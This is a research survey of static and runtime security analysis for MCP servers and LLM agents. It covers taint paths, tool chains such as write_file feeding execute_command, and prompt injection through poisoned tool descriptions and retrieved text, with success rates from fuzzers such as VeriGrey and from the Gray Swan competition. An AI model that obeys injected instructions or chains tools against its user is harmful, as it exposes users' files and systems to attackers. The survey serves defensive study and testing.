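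Indirect calls make the sources harder to find. Many servers have one function that receives every request, looks up the tool's name in a table and runs the matching handler. No line in the program calls the handler directly, so an analyser that can't resolve the table lookup may treat the handler as unused code. Among 100 JavaScript and TypeScript projects that Hou and colleagues examined by hand, 44 handled requests through this kind of general-purpose function. When the researchers switched off the component of MCP-BiFlow that connects tools to handlers, the number of confirmed cases it reported fell from 424 to 287. Li and Gao's system, MCPInspect, had a related weakness because it could not extract tools that a server registered in a loop.

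The list of sources can also omit responses from outside services. One server in Hou and colleagues' study, search-solodit-mcp, downloads security reports from an outside service and passes part of each response to `eval`, a function that runs text as code, so whoever controls the response can choose what code runs. An analyser that counts only tool arguments as sources would not mark the response as tainted.

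Missing sinks have the same effect. VIPER-MCP lists 93 dangerous functions for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python, but these cover only command injection, path traversal and SSRF. The full system missed 10 of its 130 flawed test servers, and Sun and colleagues attribute those misses to flaw types that the lists omit, such as SQL injection, in which input changes a database query.

Language models can help extend the lists of sources and sinks. Without a model to identify additional sources, MCP-BiFlow's confirmed cases fell from 424 to 324. Models also make mistakes. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that IRIS, which asks a model to propose sources and sinks, labeled Java's `Map.put` as a sink. That function only stores a value in a table in memory, and the error produced many false positives.

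### Paths that do no harm

A path in the graph may pass through code that never runs. Analysers usually assume that either branch of a condition is possible, because no algorithm can determine for every program which branches can run. They can also flag build scripts and test files that no outsider can reach, unless someone excludes their folders.

More often, the code runs but the attacker controls too little to exploit it. Suppose a tool puts a search term into the address of a fixed weather service. The analyser treats the whole address as tainted because part of it is, so it may report SSRF even though the caller can't choose which machine receives the request. Hou and colleagues rejected 216 of MCP-BiFlow's 549 groups of candidates in a first review. In 122 of these, the user's input didn't control the destination of the request, and in another 53 the destination was fixed or came only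 from the server's configuration.

Models that read code without building a graph can make the same kind of mistake. In *Hunt Them All*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser used models to review the source of about 19,000 MCP server repositories, then checked 438 of the findings by hand. They judged 56.4% of those irrelevant in context. Some were reports of SQL injection that would let a caller change a database, although the server already allowed callers to change it. But that judgment depends on assumptions about who can reach the server, and they acknowledge that some of the flaws they judged irrelevant could still be exploitable.

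### Sanitizers that are present but insufficient

The formal condition counts a function as a sanitizer if it is on a list. Whoever writes the list has judged that each function on it makes data safe, and if that judgment is wrong, the analyser will discard real flaws.

The redirect described earlier, in which a program checks an address before decoding it, shows why the judgment is difficult. If the list includes the check as a guard, the analyser deletes the path and reports nothing. If it doesn't, the analyser also flags every program that correctly decodes the address before checking it.

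To tell the two programs apart, an analyser has to work out which facts about a value remain true after each transformation. OpenAI says that Codex Security sometimes does this by turning the code into logical constraints and using a solver to check whether any input satisfies them all.

Other checks correctly verify a property that has little to do with the danger. The text-editing server requires a path to be absolute, which means it starts from the root of the file system, before putting it into a shell command. But an absolute path can still contain characters with a special meaning to the shell. The database server that scored 73 in getcommit.dev's study checks that a query begins with `SELECT`, the SQL keyword for reading data. But its connection accepts several statements at once, and the check covers only the first.

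A check added to fix a reported flaw may still be inadequate. Shi and colleagues describe Markdownify, a server that converts web pages into a simple text format and would fetch internal addresses on request. A contributor added a filter from another project to block private addresses, but a user later pointed out that every known way around the original filter also worked on Markdownify's. Four of the 41 repairs Shi and colleagues examined left the flaw exploitable.

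An analyser can rely on some defenses more than others. Sun and colleagues rank passing each argument to a program separately as the strongest, because it leaves no command string for an attacker to alter. In bytebot, this would mean passing the path to the file-writing program as a single argument, without a shell. A list of permitted values works only if every value on it is safe, and a check that a path stays inside a folder must come after every change to the path.

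When a check is doubtful, MCP-BiFlow keeps the path and records the check as evidence. Fixed rules dismiss the clear cases, and a model assesses the ambiguous ones. When Hou and colleagues removed the model from this step, confirmed cases stayed at 424, but rejected cases fell from 133 to 67, leaving more for people to resolve. The model therefore reduced manual work on this set without discarding any confirmed flaws.

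### Counting findings across the ecosystem

Because static analysis is cheap, researchers can run it on thousands of projects and report how many have problems. The results vary enormously.

Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, examined 222 Python repositories that implement MCP servers, each with more than 100 stars. They used CodeQL, the graph-based analyser Joern and, for some repositories, Cisco's MCP scanner. They matched the findings to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software mistakes. The findings totalled 15,962, and 191 repositories (86%) had at least one matching weakness.

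The 86% is the share of repositories that had findings, and the paper doesn't report how many of those findings were real. A language model drafted the 54 Joern queries, and the researchers revised them until they ran reliably, but running reliably doesn't show that a query's matches are correct. Kumar and colleagues say they sent maintainers working demonstrations of the flaws they reported, but give no count.

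Missing authorization was the most common finding, at 30% of the total. Whether it is a flaw depends on the deployment, since a server that only its owner can reach may not need authorization. Padilla similarly points out that no study of source code can show what access control a deployed server enforces.

Kumar and colleagues also rate 66% of the 191 repositories as high or very high risk. The rating starts from general information about each type of weakness, so every SQL injection finding gets the same score, whether or not an attacker could use it. The final scale runs from the lowest-scoring repository in the sample to the highest, so "high" means high compared with the other repositories. Adding one much worse repository could move the rest into lower bands.

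The paper's "exploit chains" also call for caution, because finding two weaknesses in one repository doesn't show that an attacker can get from one to the other. Among repositories with weaknesses in their tools, such as injection, 87% also had weaknesses in what the paper calls the protocol layer, which includes access control. But missing authorization alone appeared in 154 of the 191 repositories (81%), so most of this overlap would be expected even if the two kinds of weakness were unrelated.

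Li and Gao collected 67,057 server listings from six registries in mid-2025. They ran Semgrep's default rules on code from four of the registries and checked whether the findings were connected to tools. This flagged 833 servers, with rates from 1.2% to 4.4% across the registries. They inspected 41 of the flagged servers and judged 4 to be false positives, a precision of about 90%. They counted a finding as real if a tool parameter flowed into the sink without validation. This criterion confirms reachability but doesn't require an observed effect.

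| Study | What was analyzed | What counts as a positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 popular Python repositories | At least one finding in any of 51 weakness types | 191 repositories (86%) |
| Li and Gao | Servers listed in four registries | A Semgrep finding connected to a tool | 833 servers (1.2% to 4.4%, depending on the registry) |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 repositories | A path that human reviewers confirmed | 87 servers (0.6%) |
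| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | A previously unknown flaw with an observed effect | 106 flaws (under 0.3% of repositories, even at one each) |

The rates fall as the required evidence gets stronger, but the difference between 86% and 0.3% doesn't measure false positives. Kumar and colleagues looked for many more types of weakness, and in more popular projects. Sun and colleagues counted only new flaws of three types, on servers that their system could start and attack successfully.

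Estimates for the whole ecosystem can also apply a rate to the wrong total. Oliveira and Fiser sampled 2,287 of their models' findings and confirmed 93, or 4.1%. They multiplied this rate by 19,000 repositories to estimate that about 770 were vulnerable. But 4.1% is a share of findings, and the sample came from just over 15,000 findings. Applying the rate to those gives a little over 600 flaws, possibly in fewer repositories, since one repository can have several. Neither estimate includes flaws that the first model did not report.

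## Links that exist only when the model runs

In ordinary software, taint analysis mostly follows lines of code in which one function calls another or passes it a value. In software that uses a language model, the model's output may determine which function runs next and what text it receives. The model may also call several tools in a row even though no tool's code mentions the others. An analyser that finds links only from calls in the source code will miss the ones the model creates.

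### The model's choice of tool and arguments

*Make Agent Defeat Agent*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, describes a flaw of this kind in a popular open-source agent, which its developers have since fixed. The agent accepts requests over the web and has three tools: a document search, a web search, and a document search that checks permissions. If the input to the permission-checking tool contains a certain keyword, the tool splits the input at a colon and passes the second part to `eval`, which runs it as code.

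An attacker asks in plain English for a document search with permission checks, but puts code where the search term should be. The agent forwards the request to the model, which returns a short structured message that names the permission-checking tool and gives the attacker's text as the tool's input. The agent looks up the tool by name and calls its general-purpose `run` method, and the text reaches `eval`.

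An analyser could lose this path at two points. The attacker's text goes into a call to the model and comes back in the reply, but no code in the agent copies it from one to the other. Unless someone has specified that the reply depends on the prompt, the taint stops there. The call to `run` is the other problem, because it could lead to any of the three tools. When Liu and colleagues traced callers backward from `eval`, their static analysis reached the search handler and found nothing that called it. (Their system, AgentFuzz, uses such partial chains to aim its runtime tests.)

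Static call graphs can also miss calls in software without language models. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) uses calls observed in running programs to find edges missing from the graphs of three widely used analysers. Android apps pose a similar problem because the operating system calls much of their code. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFlow* that analysers such as FlowDroid handle this by modeling what the system does. With a language model, however, the choice of tool depends on natural-language text, so the code alone can't show which tool a given prompt will trigger.

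An auditor looking for flaws rarely needs to know which tool the model actually chooses. It is enough that the model could choose the permission-checking tool, and the source code lists the available tools. The actual choice matters more to someone investigating an attack, who has to work out which tool let the malicious text in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), which addresses this task, concludes that static analysis alone generally can't identify the call when a model picks each action in a loop. The paper's own analysis also can't resolve calls from the agent framework LangChain to tools, so it loses taint paths that pass through those calls.

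For an MCP server, an auditor can often avoid the problem. The model is outside the server, so the analyser can start at the handler's parameters and treat their values as hostile, as VIPER-MCP does. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, does the same for agent applications, treating a function's parameters as sources once the analyser recognizes the function as a tool. Across 67 agent repositories, Cui's system found 23,866 sensitive operations and evidence that 9,821 of them (41%) depended on a recognized source. The other 59% are not necessarily safe, because the analyser cannot distinguish an operation with no dependency from one whose dependency it failed to recover.

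### Ignoring the model's output or distrusting all of it

In an agent application, the prompt, the call to the model and the tools may all be in one program. The analyser then needs a rule for handling the model's output, and the simplest is to treat it like any other data.

LLMSmith, an earlier static analyser, looks for chains of calls from an agent's user-facing functions to a dangerous operation, but it has no special handling for calls that depend on a model's reply. Liu and colleagues ran it on 20 popular agents in which LLMSmith and AgentFuzz together had found 35 flaws. LLMSmith found 10 of them and missed 25. Liu and colleagues attribute nine of the misses, about a quarter of the known flaws, to indirect calls like the one in the search example, and the other 16 to LLMSmith's list of only three dangerous functions.

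LLMSmith also produced 332 false positives, partly because it matched functions by name and so sometimes linked functions that never call each other. An analyser can therefore miss real links and report false ones in the same program.

The opposite rule is to treat all model output as untrusted. *TaintP2X*, a system that He, Wang and colleagues built for Python programs, starts from a list of 97 functions that return a model's output. It then uses a model to search the surrounding code for wrappers that developers have written around those functions. Static analysis traces the output from all of these functions and wrappers to any of 236 sinks.

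In the search example, this rule would taint the model's reply as soon as it arrived, which would close the first gap. The rule doesn't determine which tool `run` leads to, so the underlying analyser still has to resolve that call.

The rule works best when the program uses the model's output directly. In gpt-engineer, a program that edits code, the model chooses which files to change. The program puts the name of a workspace folder in front of each path the model returns, but doesn't check where the combined path leads. He et al. used a prompt to make gpt-engineer create a file outside the workspace. The flaw was in an argument that the developers trusted because it came from the model, not in a hidden choice of tool.

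TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws (77%), and LLMSmith found 17. But LLMSmith couldn't analyze 13 of the 35, including all those involving databases, file access or SSRF. On the 22 code injection flaws both could analyze, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith found 17. The overall difference therefore comes almost entirely from the range of flaws each tool supports, and is weak evidence that tainting the model's output finds more flaws.

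On 4,772 popular repositories, TaintP2X's static analysis reported 263 paths, of which 95 were real flaws and 168 were false alarms, a precision of 36%. In many model calls, the developer wrote the whole prompt, so an outsider cannot influence the reply. TaintP2X discards these paths, then uses a model to judge whether any sanitizers on the remaining paths are adequate. These two steps left 78 real flaws and 36 false alarms, raising precision to 68%. He et al. count only four real flaws among the discarded paths, but the number of real flaws fell by 17, so the loss may be larger than they report. They submitted 40 issues to developers, who confirmed seven.

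An analyser that distrusts the model's output also rightly avoids counting an instruction to the model as a sanitizer, since the model may not follow it. Liu and colleagues found that agent developers often rely on an instruction to refuse dangerous requests, even where ordinary code could sanitize the input. Microsoft's agent TaskWeaver has such an instruction.

AgentFlow builds a graph from the declarations that developers write for agent frameworks. In one example, a research agent can search the web and hand its work to a second agent, which can send email if someone approves. No function in the program calls the email tool, but the program declares which tools each agent has and which agents it can hand work to. AgentFlow turns each of these declarations into an edge and marks the approval as a gate on the path. The graph contains every call that the declarations permit, including calls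 the model is unlikely to make.

AgentFlow found paths from a prompt to a sensitive tool in 238 of 5,399 agent programs. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its reports by hand and judged 73 correct. Of the 27 false alarms, 25 had a valid path, but to an operation that did little harm, such as a read-only database query. The permissive graph therefore caused few of the false alarms, and better descriptions of the sinks would have removed more of them than better predictions of the model's choices. The researchers also inspected 100 agents that had sensitive tools but no reports, and found nine missed risks. Most involved custom code around the tools, or tools that the program attached while running.

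### Two tools that never call each other

The script attack on the file-and-command server is a tool chain in which `write_file` saves a forbidden command in a file and `execute_command` runs the file. Zha and colleagues point out that a conventional call graph has no edge between the two tools' handlers, even if the analyser has the complete source code of both.

It is tempting to conclude that only running the software can reveal such chains. The argument goes as follows:

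1. An analyser can report a chain only if its graph contains a path through it.
2. A conventional call graph takes its edges from calls in the source code.
3. No line of source code leads from the first tool to the second, because a model or a user chooses the order at runtime.
4. The conventional call graph therefore contains no path through the chain.
5. Static analysis therefore cannot find the chain.

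*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that techniques that model data flows from static code "would likely fail" because a language model decides at runtime which tools to call and how to process the data.

The first three statements are true of the file-and-command server, and the fourth follows from them. The fifth follows only with the added premise that static analysis can use only edges that come from calls. That premise is false, because static analysis only has to avoid running the software. The code of `write_file` shows that it saves text the caller chooses, and the code of `execute_command` shows that it can run a saved file. An analyser can combine these facts and add an edge meaning "the output of this tool could feed that one".

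The analyser also doesn't need to predict the order of the calls, because the server accepts them in any order, including the dangerous one. If the server is remote and has no login, an attacker can send both calls directly, without going through a model.

Lin and colleagues themselves build a graph of links between tools before running the agent. Their system compares the type of data each tool returns with the types the others accept, then uses a model to check whether each match makes sense. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) also links tools when one saves content that another can later read or execute. A manual check found 183 of 200 sampled chains correct. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) uses a model to identify tools that take in outside content, read private data or send data out, based only on the tools' descriptions and input schemas.

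The argument is stronger when the harm depends on what the model does with the data. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email the payment date in a transaction record to an auditor. The file-reading tool returns the whole record, including a credit card number. The user wanted the agent to read the file and send an email, so harm occurs only if the model copies too much into the message. They tested 2,337 chains of this kind on five real agents and found that 759 (32%) sent excess data. A static graph could include all of these chains, but it wouldn't show which ones would expose too much on a given run.

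Running an agent doesn't guarantee that a tester will find delayed effects, either. Liu and colleagues reviewed 83 dangerous operations that AgentFuzz had tested but not reported. One was a real flaw in the agent Devika, which stored the attacker's text during one exchange and passed it to the dangerous operation only during a later one.

### How SCAN-MCP rebuilds the links

SCAN-MCP, a system by Zha and colleagues, first collects the code of each tool's handler and the local functions it calls. A model then describes the tool in a standard form consisting of a short summary and any sources and sinks, each with a type from a fixed list. The model should also quote the code that supports each source and sink.

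Next, a model answers two yes-or-no questions about every ordered pair of tools A and B on a server. The first is whether something A produces, such as a file or a database record, could feed into B, which would mean a possible data flow. The second is whether A could set up a condition that B needs, which Zha and colleagues call enablement. A yes to either question creates an edge from A to B.

The browser-automation server mentioned earlier shows why enablement matters. In the attack, one tool opens a hostile web page and another clicks the page's file-selection control. Neither has to read the private file, but they prepare the destination for a third tool, which uploads the file from the user's machine to the attacker.

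Fixed rules search the resulting graph. SCAN-MCP keeps a sequence of different tools *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t<sub>k</sub>* as a candidate chain if:

- *k* is between 2 and 4;
- there is an edge from each tool to the next, and at least one of these edges is a data flow;
- *t*<sub>1</sub> has a type of source that an outsider could control;
- *t<sub>k</sub>* has a type of sink on a list of potentially damaging operations.

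The script attack satisfies all four conditions. `write_file` accepts text from the caller, `execute_command` runs commands, and the saved file provides the data flow between them. The rules don't check whether a particular script would work, so a model examines the available code of both tools and drafts an attack with a predicted effect.

Checking pairs of tools first keeps the search manageable. A server with 22 tools has 462 ordered pairs but 185,262 possible sequences of two to four different tools. At the rate Zha and colleagues measured, checking all the pairs costs about 19 cents in model use. Across 100 sampled servers, the system rejected 79% of 9,871 proposed links, and each rejection rules out every sequence that depended on that link.

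The model can miss links because it answers the questions about pairs from the tools' names and summaries, without seeing their code. If a summary doesn't mention that a tool leaves a temporary file behind, the graph may never include the resulting edge. Later steps examine code, but only for chains already in the graph.

### What the analysts confirmed

Zha and colleagues collected 10,121 servers between April and July 2025, which offered 90,200 tools. SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 findings, of which 8,422 (31%) were tool chains. This is a share of reports, not necessarily of real flaws. Several reports can also describe much the same problem, and grouping similar chains leaves 6,848 groups.

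In the random sample of 100 servers, analysts reproduced the predicted effect for 124 of 150 findings: 105 of the 130 about single tools and 19 of the 20 about tool chains.

A reported chain might be a flaw in its last tool, preceded by unnecessary calls. To check, the analysts ran the last tool of each of the 19 confirmed chains by itself, with the same starting state and privileges. They included repeated and encoded inputs. The predicted effect never occurred. Another input might have worked, but the result is good evidence that these effects depended on the earlier calls.

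The analysts called the tools through the servers' MCP interface, so the tests show that the servers permit these sequences, but not how often a model would carry one out for an attacker. That frequency matters little on a server that strangers can contact directly, but a great deal on a local server that only the user's own assistant can reach.

The sample of 20 chain reports is also small. If the reports were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the precision would run from about 75% to almost 100%. But the 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers, so the estimate is less certain than that. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of the chain reports in the full collection but none of those in the sample, so the precision on large servers is unknown.

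Zha and colleagues ran four other analysers on the same 100 servers and applied the same test to their findings. AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses a model to analyse code. In another comparison, they gave SCAN-MCP's main reasoning model the raw source code without the rest of the system.

| Analyser | Single-tool findings confirmed | Tool-chain findings confirmed | Overall precision |
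|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 27 of 141 | None reported | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 70 of 191 | None reported | 37% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 0 of 2 | None reported | 0% |
| A model reading raw code | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 | 83% |

Semgrep, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner reported no chains because, as configured for this test, they examined each tool separately. Cisco's scanner also checked only whether each tool's code matched its description, so we can infer little from its poor result about how well it does that.

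Of the 126 findings from the model that read raw code, the analysts confirmed 64, including six chains, so a model can find some chains by reading the source without an explicit graph. SCAN-MCP found the same six and 13 more. When Zha and colleagues removed the reasoning about pairs of tools, SCAN-MCP's single-tool results stayed the same, but it found no chains. When they instead removed the step that isolates each handler's code, SCAN-MCP again found no chains, and the analysts confirmed only 46 of its 215 findings.

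### What SCAN-MCP missed

Semgrep found five confirmed single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP missed, AI-Infra-Guard found 43, and the model reading raw code found 44. Even if these groups overlap completely, the sample contained at least 149 confirmed single-tool flaws. SCAN-MCP found 105 of them, or at most about 70%.

The system's own filters caused some of the losses. Of the 44 confirmed flaws they discarded, mentioned earlier, 36 were single-tool flaws and eight were tool chains. The full system reported another 19 real chains, so the sample contained at least 27, and the system again reported about 70% of the known total.

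Both figures are upper limits. Zha and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of all real flaws that a system finds. If the model that summarized a tool overlooked a sink, for example, the flaw could be missing from the results with or without the filters. Zha and colleagues suggest building a test set of known flaws to estimate recall for the kinds of flaws it includes.

SCAN-MCP also couldn't resolve 9,654 of the 90,200 tools (10.7%) and excluded them from the search for flaws. It doesn't analyze the code inside third-party libraries, so it can miss an effect that occurs only there.

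SCAN-MCP also looks for chains only within one server, although a host can connect to several. If `write_file` came from one server and `execute_command` from another, and both had access to the same disk, the script attack would still be possible, but SCAN-MCP would find no chain because it would analyze the two servers separately. To find the chain, an analyzer would need the code of both servers and the host's configuration.

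## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions and retrieved data

A graph of tools shows which calls a model could combine, but not what would make the model combine them against its user's interests. The cause is often text that an outsider wrote and the model read. Such text counts as prompt injection, or as tool poisoning if it is in a tool description, only if the model follows it as if the instruction came from its user or developer. If every model ignores a sentence on a web page, that sentence is only an attempted injection.

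Prompt injection through tool descriptions or retrieved data differs from command injection in a handler because the model misinterprets the input, rather than a shell. A shell follows a fixed grammar, so a programmer can work out which characters would start a new command, and can avoid the problem by passing each argument separately. A model has no such grammar. The host can put markers around untrusted text and ask the model to ignore any instructions between them, but the model may follow them anyway.

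An attack can combine hidden instructions with a flaw in a tool's handler. Hidden text on a web page might lead a model to call `write_file` with a path outside the project folder, which the flawed handler would accept. Fixing the handler would block that path, but the same text could still make the model overwrite a file inside the folder, even with the handler working correctly.

### One text, different results

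Whether a text works as an instruction depends on the model, the host and the surrounding context. Context matters because ordinary documentation also contains instructions for the model. In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) describes a popular server, context7, whose description of one tool requires the model to call it before another. The instruction is legitimate because the second tool needs the first one's output. Similar wording would be part of an attack if the first tool were secretly recording the user's requests.

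The result also depends on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Each attacker controlled one piece of data in an agent's task, such as an email. The researchers later tried 2,679 of the successful texts on every model, and 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL. Texts that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. Some texts failed on a second try against the same model they had originally worked on.

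In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues connected seven hosts to a server with four poisoned tools and made harmless requests, such as adding two numbers (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, 2026). Three of the hosts ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5, so comparing them shows the effect of the host while the model stays the same. In the table, "safe" means the attack failed, and "partial" means it went ahead with warnings or limits.

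| What the poisoned description tries to cause | Claude Desktop | Continue | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private files passed to the tool | Safe | Safe | Partial |
| A log of the user's tool calls | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| A link that hides its destination | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| A script downloaded and run | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The misleading link shows most clearly how the host can affect an attack's outcome. In Claude Desktop, the model refused to create the link. In Continue, an extension for a code editor, the model created it, but the user could see the real address by hovering over it. Claude Code runs in a terminal, where, according to Huang and colleagues, it could not produce such a link, so the attack would have failed even if the model had followed the tool description.

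The other differences are weaker evidence. The study reports one verdict for each combination and no success rates, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The coding assistant Cursor failed all four tests, but its default setting used several models, so the host may not be the cause. Cursor and another host, Cline, were also rated "unsafe" for running a remote script "when explicitly instructed", which is not prompt injection if the user gave the instruction.

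Huang and colleagues' results support the claim that the choice of client matters. They also conclude that it matters more than the choice of model, but they did not vary the model systematically within each client, so their results cannot establish which matters more.

### What can be established without running a model

Static analysis can show whether the conditions for an attack are present, such as a path for untrusted text to reach the model, but not whether the model will follow instructions in that text. To find such a path, an analyser can treat the model's input as a sink and trace data to it from web pages, emails or comments. The path exists if a handler returns the full text of a page rather than only a status code.

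In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) call a tool vulnerable if an attacker's text can reach the model's input in a form that can still carry an instruction, whether or not any particular model obeys it. They define it this way because an attack's success depends on the chosen text and model, while the data flow is a property of the tool.

This definition gives auditors something more stable to look for, but it covers many tools that are working as intended. A tool for reading web pages has to return what outsiders wrote, so its developer may be unable to remove the "flaw" without removing the function, as with tools built to run any command. The finding is most useful as a reachability claim, which the owner of a deployment can combine with other facts.

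Another such fact is whether the same session includes a tool that could do harm. The file-and-command server retrieves nothing from the web, but if a user also connects a server that fetches web pages, the same model can read a stranger's text and call `execute_command`. An auditor needs the host's configuration to discover this, as with tool chains that span two servers.

An auditor can also check whether a description matches its code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define a mismatch formally. Let Φ<sub>claim</sub> be the functions that the description claims and Φ<sub>act</sub> the functions in the code. Let Ψ<sub>claim</sub> and Ψ<sub>act</sub> be the disclosed and actual effects on the tool's surroundings, such as saved files or data sent elsewhere. A tool is inconsistent if:

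Φ<sub>claim</sub> ≠ Φ<sub>act</sub> or Ψ<sub>act</sub> ⊄ Ψ<sub>claim</sub>

The second condition means that the tool has at least one effect that the description does not disclose.

DCIChecker collects a tool's description, its handler and the local functions that the handler calls. It then queries a model twice, first on whether the description and code agree, then on whether they disagree. If the two answers conflict, another query to the model decides between them. On 400 manually checked tools, DCIChecker found 47% of the mismatches using the first query alone. Using the second alone, it found all of them, but 21% of its findings were wrong. The full procedure found 97.5% of the mismatches, and 4% of its findings were wrong.

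The 97.5% would probably not hold for the whole collection. Half of the 400 reviewed tools were ones DCIChecker had flagged, but it flagged only 1,907 of the 17,030 tools with usable descriptions. The reviewers found five mismatches among the 200 unflagged tools. At that rate, the 15,123 unflagged tools in the collection would contain about 380 mismatches, and DCIChecker would have found roughly 83% of the total, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only five misses.

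A mismatch between a tool's description and its code is also different from tool poisoning. In the most common kind of mismatch, at 35% of the total, the description listed more than the code could do. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates, which could easily be a copying mistake. A poisoned description may still match its code. If the `write_file` description included an instruction to put private data in every file, the handler would write that data exactly as described.

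### Predicting the risk without the code

Some servers can't be inspected this way because only the company that runs them has the code. Zhang and colleagues examined 18,770 entries in the official MCP registry and found that 3,007 (16%) offered a remote address but no released package or link to source code. Testing a live service can also be risky, since other people's agents might read the attack text.

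Zhang and colleagues use the term "no-box" for an analysis that has only a system's public description to work from. Their system, MCPSEC, receives the tools' names, descriptions and input schemas, and works in two stages:

1. A model guesses what lies behind each tool, such as an outside service, a cache or a database. It includes doubtful guesses on purpose, to avoid missing a risk. Ordinary code then assembles the guesses into data flows and discards any without a path from an outsider's text to the tool's output.
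2. A model assesses whether the text would arrive intact, who could plant it, whether the output could express an instruction, and whether anything would filter it. For each flow it considers vulnerable, it describes a possible attack and the assumptions behind it.

In one case, MCPSEC predicted that a Slack tool for changing a user group's name might also return the group's existing description, which another person could have written. The source code supported this prediction. Testing it on the live service would have required a paid workspace and special permissions.

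The researchers tested MCPSEC on 177 tools from 20 popular servers with public code, without giving it the code. To confirm a flaw safely, they put a harmless marker in an outside source they controlled, such as the text of a software issue, and checked whether the tool returned it. They then replaced the marker with injection text inside their own copy of the server, so the injection text never appeared on a public service. They confirmed that 95 tools could deliver such text to a model, and MCPSEC had flagged 94 of them.

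MCPSEC's recall of 98.9% is less impressive given that it flagged 143 of the 177 tools. Flagging every tool would have found all 95 confirmed flaws. An agent working from the same descriptions flagged 98 tools and found 81 of those flaws. Confirmed flaws therefore made up 83% of the agent's findings and 66% of MCPSEC's. These figures don't fully measure precision, and the study cannot give a false positive rate, because the other 82 tools are not known to be safe. Some were too risky to test or required a subscription.

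Reviewers who read the source code judged 35 of the 143 predicted attacks (24.5%) implausible, usually because the tool returned an identifier, a count or a status code instead of the outsider's text, not because it had a defense against injection. Descriptions often omit this detail, so a prediction based on them remains a hypothesis. The predictions cost an average of $1.65 per server, which makes them a cheap way to choose which tools to examine next.

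### What a success rate measures

Runtime probing can measure how often attacks succeed, but only for the model, host and set of attacks tested. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early automated system for this. The system starts with a collection of attack texts, uses a search algorithm to choose which ones to revise, and treats the agent as a black box. It had a success rate of 71% against an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates work such as handling email and bank transfers, and 70% against an agent using GPT-4o on another benchmark, VWA-adv. Both rates were nearly double those of handwritten attacks.

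*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the search more information by recording which tools the agent calls, with what arguments and in what order. If an unsuccessful text produces a new sequence of calls, VeriGrey keeps it and has a model write variations on it. Texts that trigger a new tool, or a new step from one tool to another, get extra variations. Conventional fuzzers, which test programs with many varied inputs, often keep an input if it makes the program run a new branch of code. This works poorly for agents because much the same code may run whatever the model does.

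On AgentDojo, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of its attack goals against an agent using GPT-4.1, compared with 37.7% for a black-box system modeled on AgentVigil. The gap was smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash (47.4% against 36.8%) and Qwen-3 235B (81.7% against 67.6%). Without feedback from tool calls, VeriGrey's success rate with GPT-4.1 fell to 59.6%, and its rate on the hardest goals fell from 43.3% to 21.6%. Most of its remaining advantage over the black-box system came from how its model rewrites the texts.

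In these figures, a goal counts as achieved if at least one run achieves it. Each test allowed up to 100 runs for an average of 8.7 goals, or about 11 runs per goal. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, 11 runs would produce at least one success 69% of the time. A result of 70.7% could therefore occur even if most individual runs failed. It is also not comparable with AgentVigil's 71%, which came from an agent using a different model.

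VeriGrey's tests are also stronger evidence than the client comparison that the host matters. On about a third of the AgentDojo tasks, Zhang and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 as the model but added defenses around it. Marking tool results as data and asking the model to ignore instructions in them lowered VeriGrey's success rate only from 69.7% to 67.6%. Limiting the agent to tools that the model had judged necessary before starting each task lowered it to 17.4%. Without an attack, the agent completed 81.7% of its tasks with this limit and 85.0% without it.

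VeriGrey also worked on agents in everyday use. It achieved nine of ten attack goals against Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, compared with six for the black-box system. The agent was set to act without asking for approval, so these results don't apply to someone who reviews every action.

One failed attempt proves little, because a model that resists one wording of an attack may follow another. In a test on the personal assistant OpenClaw, researchers chose ten harmful skills from its public registry. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that OpenClaw can load. As published, only one of the ten succeeded with each of three models. After VeriGrey rewrote them, with up to 20 runs per skill, ten succeeded with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

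Results from Gray Swan's competition can be counted by attempt or by scenario, and the scenario count matters more when an attacker can keep trying. Across about 272,000 attempts, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attackers succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The competition's rates also depend on its rules. Attackers could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which made their task easier than most real attacks. But most scenarios made it harder by also requiring the agent's final answer to hide what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its answer met the conditions in only about half of those.

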